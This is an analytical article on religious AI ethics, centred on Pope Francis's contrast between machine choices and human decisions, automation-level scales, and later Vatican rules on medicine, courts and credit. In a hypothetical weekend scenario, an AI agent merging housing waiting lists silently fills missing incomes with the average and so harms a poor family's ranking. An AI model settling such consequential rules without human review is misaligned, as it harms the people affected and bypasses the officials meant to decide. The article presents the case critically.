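# Decision support and decision delegation in religious AI ethics

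## What separates an algorithm that advises from one that decides?

Churches, popes and interfaith groups have published many statements on artificial intelligence (AI), which commonly hold that an algorithm may advise a doctor, a judge or an official but should not decide in that person's place. Pope Francis described this in 2024 as the difference between the choices a machine makes and the decisions that belong to people. "Algorithm" here means any procedure by which a computer turns information into an output, from a simple points formula to a large machine-learning system.

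In decision support, an algorithm provides information, rankings or recommendations, and a person decides what to do. In decision delegation, the algorithm's output determines the decision, either because a rule makes it binding or because in practice people always follow it. An office can therefore delegate a decision even when a person gives the final approval. Many religious writers ask for a human final decision, meaning that a person must approve or reject the output before it takes effect. That approval is a rubber stamp if it almost never changes the outcome and the person gives it without judging the case.

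The same contrast appears outside religion. The French data protection authority, CNIL (2024), holds that on some questions a system should at most offer advice and never make the final decision. It gives justice as an example, because decisions there must account for ethical concerns, social context and long-term consequences as well as likelihoods.

### The scale of automation

Engineers have long treated advice and decision as the ends of a scale. In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up ten levels of automation for the remote control of underwater machines. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) made the levels part of a method for choosing which functions of a system to automate, and how far. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risks of AI agents that companies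 build for themselves, traces its levels back to the 1978 scale. The table paraphrases the ten levels as the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman lists them in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020).

| Level | What the computer does | What remains for the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Every decision and action |
| 2 | Lays out all the options | Choosing among them |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choosing among the few |
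| 4 | Suggests one option | Adopting it or doing something else |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approving or withholding approval |
| 6 | Acts once a waiting period ends | A veto before the period ends |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Learning of it afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | Knowing to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only when its program calls for it | Possibly nothing |
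| 10 | Decides and acts regardless of the person | Nothing |

Parasuraman and colleagues also divided the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate one stage heavily and leave another to people. The division matters because automation, in their words, "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". For example, an official who receives a finished file does a different job from one who assembles it.

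### One benefits claim, five arrangements

Suppose a woman applies for a disability benefit and a clerk must award or refuse it. The office could install software in any of five ways.

(a) The software retrieves her files. This automates only the first stage, and the office is still at level 1 for the choice itself. The software produces no result for the clerk to change, and nothing happens to the claim until the clerk reads the papers and decides. The search can miss a hospital letter, and then the clerk has to notice that the letter is missing and ask for it.

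(b) The software shows a risk score, such as 82 out of 100, for the chance that the claim is unfounded. The clerk can decide against the score, but knowing when to do so requires reading the file and having some idea of how reliable the score is. If the office then adopts a rule that clerks refuse every claim scoring above 80, the score determines the outcome of those claims, even though the code hasn't changed. Delegation therefore depends on how the office uses the software as much as on the software itself.

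(c) The software recommends refusal. This is level 4, or level 5 if the clerk's approval sends the letter. To change the result, the clerk must form a contrary view and enter a different outcome. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence, makes this harder. If the clerk does nothing, the claimant waits but has not been refused.

(d) At level 6, the software refuses the claim unless the clerk objects. To prevent the refusal, the clerk must open the case before the deadline, find a ground for objecting and register it. If the clerk is off sick and misses the deadline, the software refuses the claim just as it would if the clerk had considered the case and agreed.

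(e) The software refuses the claim on its own. Levels 7 to 10 all fit this description but differ in what the clerk finds out. At level 7 the clerk learns of the refusal and can reopen the case if the rules allow. At level 8 the clerk finds out only by asking. At level 10 the clerk can do nothing, and the claimant can only appeal to someone outside the system.

On paper, the sharpest break is between (c) and (d), where the effect of doing nothing reverses, but working practice can blur it. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management about the AI systems they used daily. A recruiting director told them that once the system had made its recommendation, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". That software only recommended, so it belongs at level 4, but Lee and colleagues classed it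 as a "manager" because its recommendation stood unless somebody argued against it. They kept "assistant" for systems such as the hospital tools in their study, where checking and overriding the output was part of the professional's normal work. Their test of whether agreeing and disagreeing are about equally easy for the person is a good way to tell support from delegation.

Shneiderman objects to the scale itself because putting ten levels on one line implies that more automation always means less human control, which he thinks is false. A surgical robot automates a great deal and lets the surgeon make finer incisions than an unaided hand could. An airbag rightly gives its user no control, since there is no time to exercise any. Sheridan also remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. Software in the benefits office could draft a full decision,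 show the evidence behind each finding and let the clerk correct any of it. This would automate more than the bare score in (b) and might well leave the clerk with more control.

The objection succeeds against the scale as a guide to design, but the scale is still useful for the narrower purpose of finding out what happens to the claimant if the clerk does nothing. Shneiderman's own example of the Boeing 737 MAX shows that a formal power to override can be of little use. The designers believed the aircraft's automated control system could not fail, so they left it out of the manual, and nobody trained the pilots to switch to manual control.

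A newer version of the scale covers AI agents, software that carries out multi-step tasks. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) names five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The operator directs everything, while the observer can only watch and press an emergency off-switch. Feng and colleagues argue that developers choose how autonomous an agent is, separately from how capable it is. A very capable agent can be built to ask before each action, and a crude formula can be left to refuse benefits on its own.

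Their approver level raises a difficulty that the ten-level scale does not address. The agent contacts the user only when it is stuck or an action needs a signature, and Feng and colleagues leave open how it can reliably tell which actions are important enough to ask about. They also list "meaningless rubber stamping" as a problem to solve at this level. If the benefits software settles routine claims and passes only doubtful ones to the clerk, it determines which claimants get a human judgment.

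### Cause, authority and answerability

The question "who decides?" combines three questions. The first is what caused the outcome. A rough test is to change the software's output while holding everything else fixed. If the refusal would have become an award, the output made the difference, and so, less directly, did the people who chose the data and set the threshold. The second is who has authority, meaning whose act counts as the decision. The third is who is answerable, meaning who has to explain the refusal to the claimant and take the consequences if it was wrong.

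The party that issues a decision may not be the one that has to answer for it. Lee and colleagues define authority by who issues the consequential decision, and accountability by who must justify it, explain it or absorb its consequences. The five bank employees in their study worked with automated underwriting systems that approved or denied loans, and they had to face the customers whom the systems turned down. One loan officer, asked why one of two very similar applicants had been denied, could only apologise and admit to not knowing. Two branch managers described bankruptcies that followed natural disasters or medical-insurance troubles. They judged from experience that the system had missed something in these cases, but they had few ways to enter it. Lee and colleagues call this an "accountability-authority asymmetry". Their sixteen interviews cannot show how common it is, but they show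 that an employer can give a machine authority over decisions that its staff must still explain.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines intelligent delegation as allocating tasks while also transferring authority, responsibility and accountability, with clear roles and boundaries. Careful delegation would keep authority and accountability together, but the banks had transferred authority without accountability.

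In 1997, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the official right to decide, from real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and the initiative. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the distinction to AI: a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. If the clerk in arrangement (c) agrees every time, the clerk still has formal authority and answers to the claimant, but the recommendation causes the outcome, so real authority has gone to the software and whoever configured it.

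A demand that "a human must decide" is therefore ambiguous. It may concern formal authority, which a signature satisfies, or answerability, which is satisfied by naming an official to whom the claimant can complain. Neither the signature nor the named official guarantees that anyone's judgment affected the decision on the claim.

### In, on and out of the loop

Debates about weapons describe the same scale in terms that have spread to other fields. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorts robotic weapons by human involvement. A weapon with a human in the loop selects targets and delivers force only on a person's command. One with a human on the loop acts under the oversight of an operator who can override it, and one with the human out of the loop acts without human input. In the benefits office, these categories correspond to (c), (d) and (e).

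The labels describe a person's position relative to the loop, but not how much the person can do from that position. Human Rights Watch therefore counted some on-the-loop weapons as "fully autonomous" because their supervision is so limited that the human is effectively out of the loop. Governments do not all use the same categories. Human Rights Watch (2013) compared its terms with those of a United States military directive and noted that the American term "autonomous weapon system" covers both human-supervised and unsupervised systems.

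European data protection law has a similar test for civilian decisions. It has special rules for decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document on those rules, takes to mean decisions made without meaningful human intervention. On that reading, an algorithm's refusal still counts as solely automated if a clerk merely passes it along. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU institutions' own use of personal data, likewise describes human oversight as the active involvement of at least one human operator. According to an EDPS checklist (2026), how well such oversight works depends heavily on its design, and safeguards should be more formal and robust where the risk to people is higher.

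### Why religious writers care who judges

A regulator may want a human in the loop because people catch errors. Religious writers often share that reason, but they also want a person to judge the case even if the machine makes no errors. For Aristotle and the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, prudence (in Greek, *phronesis*) is the virtue of judging well what to do in a particular case. A prudent clerk sees that a claimant missed the deadline because she was in hospital, and that the rule was meant for a different kind of lateness. Aquinas divides the work of prudence into taking counsel, judging what it turns up, and commanding the act, which he treats as the chief part. Software can plainly contribute to the counsel. Conscience, in Catholic teaching, is a person's own judgment that a particular act is right or wrong, and many Protestants stress that each person answers for it directly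 to God. Someone who holds these views can think a machine's refusal of a claim is correct in every detail and still object that no person judged the case.

### Which religious documents bind whom

Religious statements on AI vary a good deal in authority. An encyclical is a formal teaching letter from a pope. Catholics owe its teaching serious assent, but less than they owe defined dogma. Pope Leo XIV published his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on AI and the human person, in May 2026. It addresses all people of good will but has no authority over those outside the Church.

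A Vatican note comes from one or more departments of the Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, and ranks below a papal encyclical. In January 2025, two departments issued *Antiqua et Nova*, a doctrinal note on artificial and human intelligence. The ethicist Alexander Filipović, in a commentary also titled *Antiqua et nova*, writes that the note is mainly for those who hand on the faith, among them parents, teachers, pastors and bishops, and secondarily for the wider public. The Jesuit writer Antonio Spadaro (2026), in a commentary with the same title as the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, describes the encyclical as raising the note's arguments to the level of full papal teaching. A claim made in both the note and the encyclical therefore has more weight for Catholics than one made in the note alone.

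Papal speeches and messages show what a pope thinks and often supply wording for later documents, but they usually carry less weight than an encyclical. The Holy See's diplomats at the United Nations state its position to governments, which are not bound by it.

Most Protestant churches have no office comparable to the pope's. Delegates adopt denominational resolutions by vote, and a resolution's force depends on the church's constitution. In the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant body in the United States, a resolution expresses the opinion of the delegates at that year's meeting, and no congregation has to follow it. Interfaith declarations commit the leaders, institutions and sometimes companies that sign them, usually with no means of enforcement, and a signatory's members may never have voted on the text.

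## What did Pope Francis mean by saying that machines choose and people decide?

On 14 June 2024, Pope Francis spoke about AI to the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, at Borgo Egnazia in southern Italy. He was the first pope to address a G7 summit. According to PBS's *Pope Francis will be first pontiff to address G7 summit*, he was joining a push for stronger rules on AI that followed the boom set off by ChatGPT.

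Francis's G7 speech exists in two versions. The Jesuit magazine America (2024) reported that he read out only part of his text because speakers had limited time, and that the full text entered the official record. The Holy See Press Office's *Partecipazione del Santo Padre Francesco al G7 a Borgo Egnazia* (2024) prints both versions in the original Italian. In the version he read aloud, Francis said that human beings can decide in their hearts, then immediately concluded that decisions must stay with them. Only the written text explains what a decision is, gives his example of a prisoner seeking home confinement, and includes a passage on generative AI, so the leaders in the room missed much of his reasoning.

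### The argument step by step

*Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (Holy See Press Office, 2024) contains the full English text of the speech. Francis says that a machine makes "a technical choice among several possibilities", using either well-defined criteria or statistical inference. A program that selects every loan application above a certain income applies a criterion, while a model that uses past loans to estimate who will repay makes a statistical inference. Francis grants that AI can adapt to its task and make choices independently of any person, but always to reach "the intended goal". He assumes that people have set this goal and that the machine only finds a way to reach it.

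People choose too, he continues, but they can also decide, and a decision "demands a practical evaluation". He connects this with *phronesis*, or prudence, and in part with the wisdom of the Bible. His example is government, where one decision can affect many people. In the English text, a decision is "a more strategic element of a choice", as if every choice contained a decision. The Italian more naturally means that a decision is more strategic than a choice, and so distinct from it.

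This step needs a further premise, that machines lack practical wisdom, and Francis never argues for it directly. He offers some support later in the written text, where he says that AI works by algebra and so can examine only what people have put into numerical form. He adds that it cannot propose general principles or allow for a person's capacity to surprise. These claims concern the limits of computing, so advances in computing could undermine them.

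It is also unclear what makes something a decision. If only a being with practical wisdom can make one, then machines never decide, by definition, and nobody needs to forbid them to. If a decision is any question that calls for practical evaluation, then a machine can settle one, but without doing the evaluation. Francis's warning makes most sense as a combination of the two definitions. Some questions call for a decision, a machine can only choose an answer to them, and it is wrong to let that choice replace the decision.

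Francis concludes that decision-making "must always be left to the human person", even in urgent and dramatic situations. His reason is that humanity would have no hope if people lost the ability to decide "about themselves and their lives". This reason applies to a patient deciding whether to have an operation, but it doesn't obviously apply to a judge. When a judge refuses a prisoner's request, the prisoner has not decided anything about his own life, and he would be no less free if a program refused it. A defender of Francis could reply that a people governs itself through its judges and officials, so everyone loses something when machines take over their work. If that reply fails, the case for keeping the judge has to rest on practical wisdom and on having someone who can answer to the prisoner.

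The last step is the demand for "proper human control" over the choices that AI programs make. In Italian, Francis asks for *controllo significativo* (meaningful control) over the programs' *processo di scelta* (process of choosing). "Meaningful human control" is a common phrase in the debate on autonomous weapons, which he goes on to say governments should ban. The Italian is stricter than the English in that approving a choice without examining it could hardly count as meaningful control, but more flexible in that someone can control a process without checking every result. Francis assumes that people can exercise such control, yet he writes a few lines later that neither users nor programmers will fully control the good use of advanced AI. He does not explain how much control is enough.

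### The prisoner and the risk score

Francis's main example is software that helps judges decide whether a prisoner may serve a sentence at home. It predicts how likely the prisoner is to commit the same crime again, using fixed categories such as the type of offence, behaviour in prison and psychological assessments. It may also use private details such as ethnic origin, education and credit rating. This is formally decision support, because the judge sees the prediction and then makes the ruling. Yet Francis writes in the address that the method sometimes "risks de facto delegating to a machine the last word" on a person's future.

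By saying "de facto," Francis admits that advice can turn into delegation without any change in the rules, as when the benefits clerk agrees every time. Requiring a person to make the final decision is therefore not enough to meet his demand that decisions remain with people.

Francis gives no evidence of how often this happens. He attributes it to what users believe. They feel an "irresistible temptation", he says, to draw general conclusions from a program's answer to a narrow question, and they unconsciously assume that calculated results are certain. A judge who reads that a prisoner has a 70 per cent risk of reoffending may then treat a fact about a group of similar prisoners as a fact about this one. Francis doesn't mention heavy caseloads or the fear of blame if a released prisoner reoffends, either of which could lead a judge to follow the score despite understanding its limits.

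Francis also objects that the categories may contain prejudice, and that something as minor as an unpaid parking fine from years ago could count against a prisoner. Better data and a better choice of variables would fix much of this. He then says that human beings are always developing and can surprise us, which a machine "cannot take into account". This is weak as a point about prediction, because software can use a prisoner's recent conduct, a 70 per cent risk of reoffending leaves a 30 per cent chance that the prisoner won't reoffend, and judges can't foresee surprises either.

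A better defence of the judge concerns how people use what they learn about a case. Sozio argues in the Italian journal *L'Ircocervo* that a judge's reasoning cannot be reduced to calculation because it depends on a surplus of meaning. This surplus comes from the judge's own standpoint within a situation, and it leaves room for thinking that departs from the expected pattern. Suppose the judge learns that the prisoner's elderly father is ill and has nobody else to care for him. The software could treat this as one more factor in the risk of reoffending, but the judge may see that the decision no longer depends on that risk alone.

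### What Francis had said before

Francis had been working towards this position for about eighteen months. On 10 January 2023, he spoke to Catholic, Jewish and Muslim supporters of the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a set of shared principles. *L'Osservatore Romano* published the speech as *The life and future of a human being* (2023). Using asylum seekers as his example, Francis said it was unacceptable to entrust "the decision about someone's life and future" to an algorithm. He offered little argument beyond saying that the way people treat the weakest shows how much they value human life.

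Pope Francis used milder words but gave more reasons when he addressed the Minerva Dialogues, an annual meeting in Rome of technologists, business leaders, philosophers and theologians, on 27 March 2023. According to the Holy See Press Office's *Audience with participants in the “Minerva Dialogues” meeting* (2023), he urged caution about "delegating judgements to algorithms" in social and economic matters. He said that data about people's past behaviour are often collected in secret and may contain society's prejudices. He added that nobody should use a person's past to deny them the chance to change, and that algorithms must not exclude compassion, mercy, forgiveness or hope.

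The appeal to mercy is stronger than the later remark about surprise because it does not depend on the software making mistakes. If the software correctly predicts that seven in ten such prisoners will reoffend, a judge can still ask whether this man should have a chance, and on what conditions. Mercy means treating someone better than the record requires, and a forecast cannot determine when to do that. Pope Leo XIV quotes Francis's words about mercy and hope in *Magnifica Humanitas*, where he warns against fully delegating decisions on jobs, credit and public services.

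In *Artificial Intelligence and Peace* (2023), his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024, Francis moves from the individual case to the whole system. He lists questions that AI might come to determine, including who gets a mortgage, a job, asylum or social assistance. These systems remove what he calls "different levels of mediation", which seems to mean the people who stand between a general rule and its effect on someone. A single error can then spread through many cases and add up to social inequality. Francis fears that the criteria behind decisions will become obscure, which would conceal who is responsible and let producers escape their obligations. He also warns that a system can influence people through the options it presents.

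In these three texts, Francis speaks of decisions, judgements and determinations without distinguishing between them, and he does not separate choosing from deciding. That distinction was new in the G7 address, as was the appeal to *phronesis*. Some of the address's language probably came from Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar and ethicist who advises the Vatican on AI. *The Pope's AI guru on the human impact of tech* (Heuer, 2025) prints phrases of Benanti's next to lines from the address, and both Benanti and Francis speak of a "techno-human condition". The contrast between choice and decision is not among those phrases. Benanti told Heuer that the media had exaggerated his role and that he was only a consultant who helped with documents when asked.

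### Is the difference only a matter of words?

The particular words matter very little. In 1976, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum drew a similar distinction with the terms reversed. According to Just Tech's summary of his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, deciding is a kind of computation that people can program, while choosing is the human act and comes from judgment. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith contrasts "reckoning" with "judgment" in a 2019 book, which *The Human and the Mechanical* (2024) discusses. Aquinas would probably have denied that machines choose at all. In the *Summa Theologiae* he denies that animals choose, and compares their orderly behaviour to the movement of clocks, whose order comes from the clockmaker's reason.

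Everyday usage doesn't follow Francis's terms either. A commentary on the address from the Italian university Unifortunato (2025) describes machines that have begun to "decide" as well as to "do". Francis reserves "decide" for people, but the description is consistent with his worry about the judge.

The distinction between choosing and deciding might be empty, even though several thinkers have drawn it. Suppose the software and a wise judge would release exactly the same prisoners. What would the prisoners lose if the court replaced the judge with the software? The Worden Report (2024), a blog on religion, argues that Francis's contrast is an ethical point to which he needlessly added religious language. If so, this question should have an answer that a non-believer can accept.

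Francis says in the address that an ethical decision takes into account the values at stake and the duties that follow from them, as well as the outcomes. A court, for example, owes a prisoner a hearing before someone who can consider what he says and give him reasons. If a clerk tossed a coin and the result happened to match what a careful judge would have ruled, the prisoner would still not have had his hearing. A ruling by software would not give him that hearing either, even though software is far more reliable than a coin.

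There is also the practical reply that agreement in past cases does not guarantee agreement in the next unusual one, though this reply gets weaker as the software's record gets longer. Someone who thinks only results matter can accept both points and still prefer the software wherever it makes fewer mistakes, because each of a judge's extra mistakes keeps a safe person in prison or releases a dangerous one. Francis does not say how many such mistakes would be acceptable to keep the judge.

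Some Catholic commentators thought the address needed a deeper foundation. Il Sussidiario's *PAPA AL G7/ E intelligenza artificiale* praises the passage on deciding but complains that Francis never mentions conscience, and so reduces AI to an ethical question about how to use a tool. Mentioning conscience would clarify his vague statement that people decide "in their hearts". A judge who follows her conscience has concluded that she ought to give a particular ruling, and can feel guilt if she was wrong, whereas software that produces the same ruling has reached no conclusion about its own duty.

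La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana's *Il Papa al G7, un'occasione persa* calls the speech a missed opportunity because Francis did not ground persons and morality in God, whom it says he never mentioned. He did mention God near the start, when he quoted the Book of Exodus on the skill God gives to human beings. The article is right, though, that his contrast between choice and decision makes no appeal to God. That is a loss if morality cannot stand without God, as the article holds, but it was probably an advantage with an audience of political leaders of different beliefs.

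### Does the distinction depend on an outdated picture of AI?

Part of the written address was out of date when Francis delivered it. He says that generative AI "is not really 'generative'", because it searches large stores of data, repackages what it finds and develops no new analyses or concepts. A language model normally produces text from numerical patterns learned in training, not by looking up passages and rearranging them, although some products add a search tool. Such systems can also produce new results. In December 2023, six months before the summit, Google DeepMind reported that FunSearch, a system built around a language model, had found new solutions to an open problem in mathematics, and later systems have gone much further.

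Vatican documents soon described AI differently. *Antiqua et Nova*, published seven months after the summit, accepts that AI can make certain choices autonomously and find solutions that its programmers did not foresee. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV warns that any statement about AI may soon be outdated. He describes current systems as "cultivated" more than "built", because developers create the conditions in which a system grows rather than design every detail. He adds that scientists still do not understand much of what goes on inside these systems.

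Francis's distinction between choosing and deciding does not depend on his passage about generative AI, which appears in a discussion of students and education. A machine can make a new, even brilliant, choice while still pursuing a goal that people gave it.

His reasons for denying practical wisdom to machines are harder to defend. The home-confinement tool in his example works from fixed categories, so it cannot consider anything outside them. A current language model can read the prisoner's whole file, including a letter about his sick father, and explain why the letter might matter. The model converts the words into numbers before processing them, but this no longer prevents it from handling details that nobody categorized beforehand. Smith's version of the contrast has the same problem insofar as it relies on what AI had failed to achieve by 2019.

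Leo's encyclical offers a reply that depends less on what machines can produce. He grants that AI often surpasses human intelligence in speed and computing capacity, but holds that it has no moral conscience, because it does not judge good and evil or bear responsibility for consequences. Philosophers who equate judgment with the ability to reason well about a case will dispute the claim that AI does not judge, and better systems will strengthen their objection. The claim about responsibility is harder to dispute, because a court can't discipline a program for a careless ruling, and the prisoner can't demand that it account for itself as a judge must. But if the argument rests on responsibility, it gives a reason to keep a responsible person in charge and no longer shows that the person will judge the case better.

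### An AI agent left to work over a weekend

An AI agent working on a long task makes many choices that nobody reviews. Suppose a city housing office asks an agent on Friday evening to merge two waiting lists and rank the families by need before Monday. The agent picks a file format and chooses between two spellings of a surname. It also finds that 300 families left the income box empty, and it fills each gap with the average income on the list. A mother with no income now appears to have an average one, and she drops behind families who are better off.

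By Francis's definition, all three are technical choices, since the agent selected among possibilities using criteria or inference. But the empty income boxes called for a practical evaluation. Some families may have been careless with the form, while others had nothing to enter, and an experienced official would have phoned a few of them to ask. If the wrong lies in letting a choice replace a decision, the agent could properly settle the file format but not the rule for missing incomes, because the income rule changes what happens to someone who could reasonably ask for an explanation. Francis does not state this test, but it fits his cases of the prisoner, the asylum seeker and the mortgage applicant.

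It would be hard for the office to claim that the official who started the agent made all the decisions. The official may well be answerable for the result, but never thought about the empty boxes and so evaluated nothing about them. Someone starts every program, so if starting one counted as deciding, Francis's demand would exclude almost nothing. On the other hand, his word "always", taken literally, might require a person to approve the file format.

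Advice written for other settings is hard to apply to AI agents. *From data to meaning*, a paper on nursing, recommends "epistemic heed", which means paying close attention to the AI's output while still exercising one's own judgment. A recommendation then becomes an input to prudent deliberation. This works at a bedside, where a nurse receives the alert, but most of an agent's outputs go directly into its own next step without a person considering them. Benanti, in *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*, also sees a change of purpose, describing "agentic technologies designed not merely to assist" but to surpass human faculties.

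The Catholic Herald (2026) observes that people usually start by delegating mundane decisions to machines, not openly moral questions. The housing office fits this pattern because its staff thought they were handing over a data-cleaning job, and nobody meant to let software decide which poor families would wait longer.

The Italian wording of the address refers to meaningful control over the process of choosing, which suggests a workable arrangement. The office could tell the agent to stop before adopting any rule that would change a family's place on the list. An official would then settle the rule for empty boxes once, perhaps after telephoning some of the families, instead of checking 300 entries. The agent would have to recognize when to stop, a problem Feng and colleagues left open in their account of agents that ask for approval. It could rank the list under several rules and report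 any that change the order, which takes no practical wisdom. This would catch the empty boxes, but only because someone had already seen that the agent should check for changes in a family's place.

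## Which decisions do later Catholic documents keep from machines?

Pope Francis told the G7 leaders that decisions must always stay with people, but he gave few examples. Later Catholic documents name many more, in wording that ranges from "never" to "serious doubts". The strength of the wording matters to anyone who has to follow these documents. For example, a Catholic hospital may want to know whether it can let software start a treatment, or a Catholic credit union may want to know whether it can let software refuse a loan.

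The two most important texts, the doctrinal note *Antiqua et Nova* and Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, address everyone who builds or uses AI. *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?*, published between them in March 2026, is a study by the International Theological Commission, a group of theologians who advise the Vatican's doctrinal office. Leo approved its publication, but it has less authority than the note or the encyclical. The Pontifical Commission for Vatican City State's *Linee Guida in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (guidelines on artificial intelligence, 2024) is a legal decree that took effect on 1 January 2025 and binds the city state's administration, courts, staff and contractors.

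In the table, "forbidden" means the text rules out leaving the decision to AI. "Caution" means a warning without a ban, and "accountable" means AI is acceptable as long as a person answers for the result. The numbers refer to paragraphs or, for the decree, articles.

| Decision | Text | Force | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which treatment a patient receives | *Antiqua et Nova*, 74 | Forbidden | Responsibility |
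| Who receives treatment, if cost or efficiency is the main criterion | *Antiqua et Nova*, 75 | Forbidden | Protection of the weakest |
| Interpreting law, assessing evidence and issuing rulings in Vatican City's courts | Pontifical Commission for Vatican City State, 12 | Forbidden | Human power to decide |
| Excluding people who then have no appeal | *Magnifica Humanitas*, 104 | Forbidden | Human dignity |
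| Killing in war | *Magnifica Humanitas*, 198 | Forbidden | Conscience and responsibility |
| Social and economic judgments about people | *Antiqua et Nova*, 94 | Caution | Mercy |
| Jobs, credit, public services and reputation | *Magnifica Humanitas*, 102 | Caution | Mercy |
| Medical care, loans, insurance, prosecution, early release, policing and military attacks | International Theological Commission, 40 | Caution | Unreliable data and hidden bias |
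| Administrative acts in Vatican City | Pontifical Commission for Vatican City State, 10 | Accountable | Responsibility |
| Decisions made using AI in general | *Antiqua et Nova*, 44 | Accountable | Responsibility |

The stricter rule comes from the document with less authority. The note uses the word "never" about medical treatment, while the encyclical only warns about jobs and credit.

### Medical treatment

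*Antiqua et Nova*, issued by two Vatican departments, says that decisions about a patient's treatment "should never be delegated to AI" and that responsibility for them must also stay with a person. The reason it gives is that doctors and nurses answer for their patients' wellbeing, and so must use all their skill and intelligence to make choices they can justify ethically. It says doctors must also respect the need for informed consent.

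The departments also give a separate reason for keeping people in medicine. Patients who deal with a machine instead of a doctor or nurse lose a human relationship, and their illness may become lonelier. This reason limits the use of machines even when a person makes every decision. A doctor who makes all the decisions herself but leaves a chatbot to tell a man that he has cancer has still abandoned her relationship with him. If a nurse sits with him every day while software chooses his drugs, he has a human relationship, but the software is still making a choice that the note reserves for a person.

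What the ban covers depends on what counts as a treatment decision. Some people with diabetes wear a pump that adjusts their insulin every few minutes based on their blood sugar, even while they sleep. Taken literally, the ban would rule out a pump that used AI for this. The departments probably didn't intend that, since they welcome AI that helps with diagnosis or offers new treatments. A more sensible reading is that the doctor and patient decide to use the pump and set its limits, and the pump then makes what Francis called technical choices.

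But a hospital could use the same argument to let software choose every patient's chemotherapy, on the grounds that it had decided to install the software. The note gives no rule for telling these cases apart. The test suggested for the housing office's AI agent, whether the person affected could reasonably ask for an explanation, works here too. People want to know why they are getting one cancer drug and not another, but few would ask why the pump gave slightly more insulin overnight.

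The departments also reject using AI to decide who receives treatment "based predominantly on economic measures or metrics of efficiency". The fault lies mainly in the criterion, since a committee of doctors that ranked patients by cost would commit the same injustice without a computer. Because the objection is to decisions based "predominantly" on such measures, a hospital may still consider cost among other things, as any hospital with a limited budget must.

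Other Catholic texts differ on medicine. The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Statement for the International Congress AI and Medicine* (2025), issued jointly with a federation of Catholic doctors, repeats the ban word for word. A few months later, the International Theological Commission only listed the decision to provide medical care among automated decisions that raise serious doubts. The Vatican City decree requires the state's health service to tell patients when it uses AI, and says that AI must not limit doctors' own assessments. That rule is formally met if doctors are free to reject the software's advice, even if they always accept it.

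### Vatican City's courts and offices

The most precise of these rules applies to Vatican City's judges. Article 12 of the decree lets the courts use AI only to organize and simplify their work and to search case law and legal scholarship. Interpreting the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing any ruling are "reserved exclusively for the magistrate", in the English wording of Catholic News Service's *Vatican City State puts AI guidelines in place*.

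This rule is much stricter than requiring a human to make the final decision. Predicting whether a prisoner will reoffend is part of assessing the facts, so a Vatican judge presumably could not use the risk score Francis warned about in his G7 speech, even as advice. Vatican City adopted the rule six months after that speech. The official English summary, Vatican City State's *The Principles behind the Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence*, makes the rule sound weaker. It says that AI may not take part in final decisions or replace a magistrate's judgment, but it doesn't mention the assessment of evidence.

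Organizing a case can still involve judging it. In a fraud trial with 30,000 pages of documents, a court clerk could use AI to index them, which is plainly organization. If the clerk also asks for a summary of the witness statements, the software has to select what to include, and it may omit a witness's hesitation over a date. A judge who reads only the summary has let software do part of the assessment of evidence. Legal research has the same problem when a search returns three earlier rulings but misses a fourth that supports the opposite outcome. The judge could read the statements and check the search, but the decree doesn't require either.

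The rule for administrative offices is looser. They may use AI to simplify procedures and shorten waiting times, provided that it only supports the staff and leaves them the power to decide. According to the official summary, people must always make the final decisions. Yet when Vatican City State announced the decree, it spoke of ensuring that "decisions made in an automated way" do not violate fundamental rights, which suggests that it expected some automated decisions, perhaps on minor matters.

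These rules also cover very little of the Church. The decree doesn't apply to the Roman Rota, a Holy See appeal court that hears marriage cases from many countries, or to the Vatican departments that help the pope govern Catholics worldwide. An order signed by Cardinal Michael Czerny (2026) concerns a commission of representatives from several Holy See institutions. The commission's work includes sharing information about policies on AI use inside the Holy See, so the rules for those offices are separate. Even within Vatican City, the decree leaves security to a later regulation and sets no penalty for violations. Implementing laws were due within twelve months of the decree.

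### Jobs, credit and public services

*Antiqua et Nova* uses milder wording about loans, jobs and welfare. It only repeats Francis's March 2023 call for caution, in a passage on social scoring, the practice of rating people by their behaviour, characteristics or history. It could instead have quoted his stricter words about asylum seekers from two months earlier.

Leo warns in *Magnifica Humanitas* that decisions on employment, credit, public services and reputation "risk being fully delegated" to systems that lack mercy. The word "fully" leaves open how much partial delegation he would accept. For example, a bank that lets software reject nine in ten applicants and sends the rest to a loan officer hasn't fully delegated its lending, but software alone still decides most applications.

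The International Theological Commission has a longer list, which adds mortgages, insurance, criminal prosecution, the early release of prisoners and policing. It also draws the mildest conclusion, that automated decisions in these areas raise "serious doubts". It lists military attacks alongside insurance, although Leo says outright that nobody may entrust lethal decisions to machines.

Leo criticizes such systems more severely when he discusses the people they exclude. He objects to giving an algorithm "in practice" the power to select who is worthy, without anyone bearing responsibility for that judgment. Like Francis's "de facto", the phrase "in practice" seems to cover offices where an official signs whatever the software produces. If the software in the benefits office refused the disabled woman's claim, the office could meet Leo's literal complaint by naming a manager who answers for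 all refusals.

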